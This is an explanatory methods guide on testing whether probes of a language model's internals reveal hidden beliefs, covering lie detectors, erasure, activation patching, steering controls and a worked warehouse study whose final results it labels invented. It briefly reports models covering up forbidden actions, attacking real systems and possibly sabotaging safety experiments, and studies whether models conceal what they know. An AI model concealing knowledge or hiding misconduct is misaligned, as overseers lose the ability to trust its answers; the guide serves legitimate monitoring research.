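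This second reply defends some probes that fail the use condition, but it doesn't support a hidden belief that has no effect on behavior. If the model would act the same way in every situation with or without the supposed belief, a dispositionalist has no reason to attribute it, and by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards the representation isn't used. A probe that fails one steering test may still be detecting a belief, but to claim that it is, a researcher needs to find a condition in which the belief changes the model's behavior, such as a question asked without pressure or a choice that depends on the same fact.

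Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect directly in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave two models false claims, for example that the capital of France is New York, and measured how easily each candidate answer could be decoded from the activations while the models reasoned. Strengthening one candidate's representation steered the final answer towards it in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases. This is good evidence that the models used the representations, but it doesn't show that they believed New York was the capital of France. A model can represent a wrong answer while rejecting it, and strengthening that representation may only make the model more likely to output the words.

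Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside language models partly because the models offered so little behavior to observe. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks and make many kinds of choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether behavior alone is coherent enough to justify attributing beliefs to models. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether a patient had kidney disease and whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

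They then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes depends on z through

logit(chance of yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a and b are fitted separately for each question. For the most capable models, z predicted answers that had played no part in estimating it, with AUROCs above 0.90. Weaker models were much less predictable, and allowing two numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. The models' stated probabilities were also fairly good measures of z, especially in the most capable models.

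This supports giving more weight to behavior in ordinary cases. But the models had no reason to hide anything, and a model that consistently acted on a pretended belief could produce the same pattern. Beliefs may also change with the situation. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs shifted as it reasoned, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models easily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A claim about what a model believes should therefore specify the conversation and the role.

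Intentions are even harder to determine, because the same action can serve different goals. If a model damages a safety experiment, its behavior may not show whether the damage was an accident. Redwood Research accepts that internal evidence can help by supporting one interpretation of behavior that people can already see.

### What laboratories do now

Anthropic already uses both kinds of measurement. The self-assessment from Zhang, Xia and colleagues has run since June 2026 as one of several monitoring layers and has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. It gives each conversation a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation, so reviewers can start with the most serious alarms and see what prompted them.

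The company's interpretability team is moving further towards monitoring activations. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that outputs and written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also examines models' internals to investigate misconduct after it happens, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

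Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The evidence on lie detectors supports that caution, since Cooney and colleagues concluded that current ones can't justify high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that researchers still poorly understand how well many newer monitoring techniques work, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

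## How to design a study that tells the explanations apart

When a probe classifies a statement as false and the model calls it true, there are at least seven possible explanations. A study can tell them apart only if it includes tests on which they predict different results.

| Explanation | Result it predicts | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads a confound | The probe fails when the confound points the other way | The probe stays accurate when the confound is absent or reversed |
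| The prompt or cut-off hides an ability | Another wording, worked examples or a new cut-off closes the gap | The gap survives serious attempts of this kind |
| The information is present but unused | Erasing it ruins the probe and leaves the answers alone | Erasing it changes the answers more than equal damage elsewhere does |
| The probe and the answer use different pathways | Separate interventions can change each one alone | Every intervention that changes one also changes the other |
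| The model uses the information at another layer, position or time | Interventions fail where the probe reads and work elsewhere | A thorough search finds no other place where they work |
| The label measures something else | A corrected label removes the disagreement | Independent readers confirm the label |
| The model conceals what it represents | The answer changes when the reason to conceal goes away, or the model's other choices give the truth away | Nothing conclusive, though choices that all fit the stated answer count against it |

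Several of these explanations can hold at once. In the all-YES model, a misplaced cut-off hid most of the ability, and the probe also picked up how plausible a conclusion sounded. A study should test for concealment last, because a model that consistently conceals the right answer looks much like one that is simply wrong.

### Checking what the probe reads

A flexible probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the model never computed the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the researcher:

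1. gives every distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs;
2. trains a probe of the same design to predict the random tags from the same activations;
3. subtracts the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real ones.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real grammatical tags minus its accuracy on tags assigned to words at random. Since the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network is just as accurate on the real tags, but we can learn much less about ELMo from its accuracy.

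Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

The random labels should preserve whatever shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Earlier activations worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

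Pimentel and colleagues argue that random word tags are not a fair comparison. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag, which makes the task unlike language and easy to solve by memorizing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations can help with the control task even when the tags are random, because they usually identify the word.

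A control task can't detect a confound. If every true statement in a dataset is longer than every false one, a probe for length will do far better on the real labels than on random ones, which gives it high selectivity. High selectivity therefore shows only that the labels follow some pattern in the activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property.

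A researcher can look for confounds by training classifiers on the text alone. Villuri and colleagues, for example, compared their probe's AUROC of 0.964 with 0.759 for word overlap and 0.642 for a separate text encoder. The model's logit margin is another baseline, which shows how much of the information has already reached the output scores. Even a probe that beats all these baselines may be using a confound that the text classifiers were too simple to detect.

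Testing a probe on new kinds of examples helps show whether it relies on a confound. If a dataset contains 20 versions of each logic problem, all 20 should go into either the training set or the test set. Zhang and colleagues had to withdraw their result on altered harmful requests because their test set contained versions of the training requests. Liu found a similar problem with interventions. Removing three directions lowered a classifier's accuracy on three kinds of medical error from 51.4% to 25.8%, which is below chance. But when Liu found the directions in one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Even a probe that passes these tests could depend on a confound that all the datasets share.

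### Erasing information

If a model uses the information that a probe reads, erasing it should change the model's answers. The simplest attempt would remove the probe's direction, but this often leaves enough information for a new probe to find. In the two-entry toy model, removing the probe's direction turns the activations into these:

- False statements: (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 5)
- True statements: (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 6)

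A new probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.67. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues therefore train a probe, remove its direction, and train another on what remains, repeating until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. In the toy model, the next round removes the diagonal, which sets every activation to (0, 0) and erases all other information along with truth.

Erasing a property can also damage other information in the model, so the method needs controls. Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. They also gave the erased labels back to BERT and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers toward its level before any removal, when BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, the missing labels can account for the damage.

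| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After giving the labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

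The drop to 7.1% for grammatical relations is weak evidence of use, even though it looks like the strongest in the table. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, whichever directions they are. The effect for names is smaller but more convincing, because removing random directions did so little. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much the erasure mattered, though six is too few to say much about the general relationship.

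A later method erases far more gently. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. It then finds the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part from h. In the toy model, this subtracts 1 from the first entry of every true statement and adds 1 to the first entry of every false one, so both groups become (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5). A linear probe can then no longer separate the two groups, but the activations still vary along the diagonal.

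*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the older repeated procedure with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes the differences between the class averages. With the older procedure, random removal did more damage than targeted erasure in two of three cases. This never happened with the other two methods, which gave very similar results. The paper recommends starting with mean projection because it is quicker.

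LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers. In the first section's example, where the groups differ only in whether two signs match, the averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer could still compare the signs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, positive scores of 1, 1 and 1 and negative scores of 0, 0 and 3 have the same average, but the positive score is higher in six of the nine pairs. An AUROC somewhat above 0.5 after erasure therefore doesn't mean the erasure failed.

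Erasure can also mislead when it changes the output. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes artificial "lesions" that make models write impaired language. In one group of nine lesions, removing the direction associated with each lesion undid it. But of three random removals tried on each lesion, at least one also worked for eight of the nine, and all three worked for six. Without the random removals, the nine successes would have looked like proof that the lesions worked through those directions.

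### Patching between matched prompts

Erasure asks whether the model needs a kind of information at all, while activation patching can find where it uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one.
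3. Record how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a change in the answer points to a place where the model processes the landmark. Parts of the model that detect English or a question about location won't show up, because they do the same thing in both runs. Finding them requires a different pair of prompts.

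The direction of the copying matters too. Copying from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether an activation is enough to restore the right answer. Copying the other way tests whether the model needs it. Suppose a later component C depends on two earlier ones, A and B, and the researcher patches only A:

| Patch | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
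| Restore A in a wrong-answer run | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Disrupt A in a right-answer run | Breaks the answer | No effect |

A researcher who tried only one kind of patch could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use A. Backup components cause the same error in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the effect of disrupting a component, so the component looked less than a third as important as it was.

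Patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested, and they depend on technical choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way of producing the wrong-answer run could change the interpretation. It also gives tentative evidence that some methods push the model into states it doesn't normally enter. Patches that copy only one direction have a further risk, which is that the direction may combine a distinction the model doesn't use with an unrelated way of changing the output. Sutter and colleagues describe these as parasite features.

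### Steering against equal pushes

Random directions of equal length are a common control for steering, but they can disturb a model by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) adjusts the strength of each direction until all of them have the same side effect on unrelated prompts, and only then looks at the behavior. Sadeghi and Becker also match directions by this side effect.

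In one test, a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong changed the score by 4.23, more than any of 320 random directions. The random directions averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of that effect, and directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the tested one reached 73% of it. Beating random directions is therefore good evidence that a direction matters, but it doesn't show that it is the one that matters most.

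The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B random directions do at least as well as the real one, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 19 random directions, p can't fall below 0.05, however well the real direction does. A single random direction is a very poor control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the only one tested lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, so it wasn't neutral.

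A seemingly stricter control rebuilds the steering direction after randomly swapping the labels within each pair of examples. These label-swapped directions can stay close to the original, so if one outperforms it, that is weak evidence that the original lacks a specific effect. In SteerCheck, four of 320 label-swapped directions outperformed the original, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

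A steering direction that outperforms every random direction may still not do what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user was right. In all four comparisons, steering improved answers to users who were wrong, but in three of them it worsened answers to users who were right. The model may simply have become more inclined to disagree. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found a similar problem with answer labels. Compared with random directions, the standardized steering effect was 4.94 with the original labels and about zero with the labels reversed. Including prompts on which the intended effect and a simpler one would produce different answers is as useful as testing many more random directions.

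The researcher should also vary the strength of the steering push. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the effect rose with strength, then fell as the push damaged the output. A study that uses a single strength could measure any point on this curve. They express strength as a fraction of the activation's typical length, because the same standard recipe pushed by 12% of that length in one model and 27% in another. Without this adjustment, larger models had seemed easier to steer. Correcting the units, the metric, or the choice of layer and strength was enough to remove the trend.

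A smooth curve is reassuring, but a direction the model never normally uses can produce one too. The chosen steering strength may also harm the model's other abilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose settings for four models and seven behaviors that seemed to lower scores on three standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point, then tested them on new questions. Only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

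### Models with a known answer

All these methods need testing on model organisms, where the researcher knows the truth. If a method can't find a secret that a model organism denies, its failure to find one in an ordinary model is only weak evidence that none exists. But success doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a model that developed the same behavior by itself, because training a model organism may leave traces that are easy to detect. The training can also produce a poor ground truth, as with the model whose § symbol tracked exam questions better than it tracked suspicion of the user.

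Smaller positive controls, like Liu's check that the same code could steer refusals, are useful in almost every study. Luo and colleagues recommend adding directions whose closeness to the real one is known, and reporting how close they have to be before the test detects an effect. Without a check like this, finding no effect might just mean that the experiment was too insensitive to detect one.

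### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have a standard test for whether two abilities depend on the same system. If brain damage impairs speech but spares comprehension, speech may just be more fragile. The case for separate systems is stronger if other damage does the reverse, a pattern called a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding.

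Showing that a probe's reading and a model's answer can change independently takes one intervention that changes only the reading and another that changes only the answer. For example, in the toy model with a third, unused entry, the probe reads that entry, and the model answers YES when the first entry is above 4.

| Intervention | Probe's AUROC | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Set the third entry to 0 | Falls from 1.0 to 0.5 | 0 of 6 |
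| Set the first entry to 0 | Stays at 1.0 | 3 of 6 |

The result shows that this probe and this answer rely on different entries. It doesn't show that the model has lost the information, because a new probe could still separate the statements perfectly using the first two entries.

A fixed linear probe can also produce half of the pattern automatically. The probe computes w·h + b, so shifting h perpendicular to w can't change the probe's output, however much the shift changes the model's behavior. A more demanding test trains new probes after each intervention, including in later layers. These probes should still fail when the behavior survives, and still be accurate when the behavior changes.

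Galeone and colleagues describe their results on invented countries as a double dissociation, because Gemma usually answered despite detecting that the countries were invented, while Llama's refusals seemed to bypass the detection direction. The results don't quite show a double dissociation, because neither model lost the detection signal and kept refusing. Removing that signal from Llama would test whether it still refuses without it.

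*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) comes closer by comparing two interventions of equal size in the same models. Rotating the activations harmed general next-token prediction far more than changing their length did. But changing their length lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for rotation. When the changes were twice as large, the drops were 33.5% for length and 12.4% for rotation, so the separation is only partial.

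Running many tests can also easily produce a dissociation by chance. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) requires that removing a mechanism harm the matching function more than the others, and only one of its 300 tests met that requirement. The paper rightly doesn't base a conclusion on that result.

Even a clean double dissociation doesn't prove that a model has two separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites earlier work in which distributed networks produced double dissociations without having separable parts. A language model is also a distributed network, so it is safer to conclude that its behavior and the reading taken from its internal representations can change independently under the interventions tested.

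### A worked design

Suppose a warehouse uses a model to read inspection reports and answer TRUE or FALSE to the statement "The shipment passed inspection". The model answers correctly for 96% of the shipments that passed, but only 50% of those that failed. A probe at the last token of the report correctly classifies 94% of each kind. The prompt also mentions that the warehouse is behind schedule, so someone suggests that the model knows about the failures and is covering them up.

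The researchers collect 2,400 pairs of reports that differ in one fact, such as whether a seal was broken. They use 1,000 pairs to train probes, 600 to choose settings and 800 for the final test, and no report format appears in more than one group. Before looking at the test pairs, they write down the layer, token, direction, cut-off, steering strength and decision rules, much as Xun did in the Pythia study.

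The main comparison is between steering along the probe's direction and equally disruptive random steering, on reports of failed shipments. The researchers decide that a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60% would be large enough to matter. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 trials per arm. Detecting a rise to 70% would take about 90, and detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,560.

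The 385 trials in each arm have to be independent. If the researchers used 20 versions of each report, and answers to versions of the same report had a correlation of 0.1, they would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many trials, or about 1,120 per arm. Running every report in both arms can reduce the number. If steering corrected 15% of the answers and made another 5% wrong, about 155 reports would be enough. Three equally important comparisons would raise the requirement from 385 to about 513 per arm if they had to share the 5% risk of a false positive. The researchers therefore name one main comparison and use 400 reports in each arm.

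They run the cheap tests first. The results in the last column are invented.

| Step | Test | Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label | Two people judge 200 reports without seeing any model output | Correct the labels if agreement is below 98% | 99.5% agreement |
| 2. Prompt and cut-off | Other wordings, both answer orders, worked examples, a refitted cut-off | Stop if accuracy comes within 5 points of the probe's | 79%, against 94% for the probe |
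| 3. Confound | Text classifiers and a control task, on new report formats | Stop unless the probe's AUROC is at least 0.05 above every baseline | 0.96, against 0.64 for the best baseline |
| 4. Use | Steer where the probe reads, with 400 reports per arm | Used if the 95% interval is above 0; no effect of the chosen size if it stays below 10 points; otherwise inconclusive | 52% correct, against 50% with random steering |
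| 5. Location | Patch at one other place, chosen on the 600 pairs | Used there if answers change at least 10 points more often than with a control patch | 58%, against 4% |
| 6. Pathways | Erase the result where the probe reads; check the probe during the patch in step 5 | Different pathways if each intervention changes only its own target | Only its own target each time |
| 7. Concealment | Remove the line about the schedule; ask for a decision that depends on the seal | Investigate further if correct answers rise by 10 points or the decisions reveal the failure | 51% correct, against 50%; decisions fit the wrong answers |

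In step 2, a better prompt and cut-off raised overall accuracy from 73% to 79%, so they explain some but not most of the gap. If accuracy had reached 90%, the researchers would have stopped and recommended a new prompt.

The difference of 2 points in step 4 has a 95% interval of about −5 to 9, so the researchers can exclude a rise of 10 points but not one of 5. They also check reports of shipments that passed, because a push that only made the word FALSE more likely would improve results on one half of the data while worsening them on the other. Since the result is null, they also check that the same code can change an answer when it uses a direction known to work.

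For step 5, they take pairs in which the model answers both reports correctly. They copy an activation from the report of the failed shipment into its twin and check whether the answer becomes FALSE. As a control, they copy an activation from another report of a shipment that passed. The patch that changes the answer is at the sentence about the seal, in an earlier layer. When the answer changes, the probe usually still classifies the shipment as passed. When they instead erase the result where the probe reads, new probes there fall to chance, but the answers hardly change.

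In step 7, the model is asked how many replacement seals to order. If it represented the seal as broken and was only hiding this to protect the depot, it might order one anyway. It doesn't, and removing the line about the schedule makes no clear difference. A model trained to deny failures everywhere could produce the same results, so concealment remains possible, but there is no evidence for it.

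The results best fit the explanation that the probe and the answer use different pathways. The researchers could report that the inspection result is readable at the end of these reports, and that steering it there changes correct answers by less than 10 points. These findings would not support the claim that the model knows the shipment failed and is lying about it.

### What a paper should report

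- The exact claim, including the model, prompts, layer and token. Joshi and colleagues would also have researchers state whether it concerns an association, the average effect of an intervention, or what would have happened in a single case.
- The choices fixed before the final test, and how many layers, directions and strengths the researchers tried first.
- The probe, the logit margin, the answers and a text-only baseline, scored on the same examples with the same metric.
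- How the researchers split the data, with error margins that treat versions of one prompt as a group.
- The effect of each intervention at every strength, compared with many equally disruptive controls, and its effect on unrelated abilities.
- A positive control and the smallest effect the study could have detected.
- Every planned test that failed or was inconclusive.
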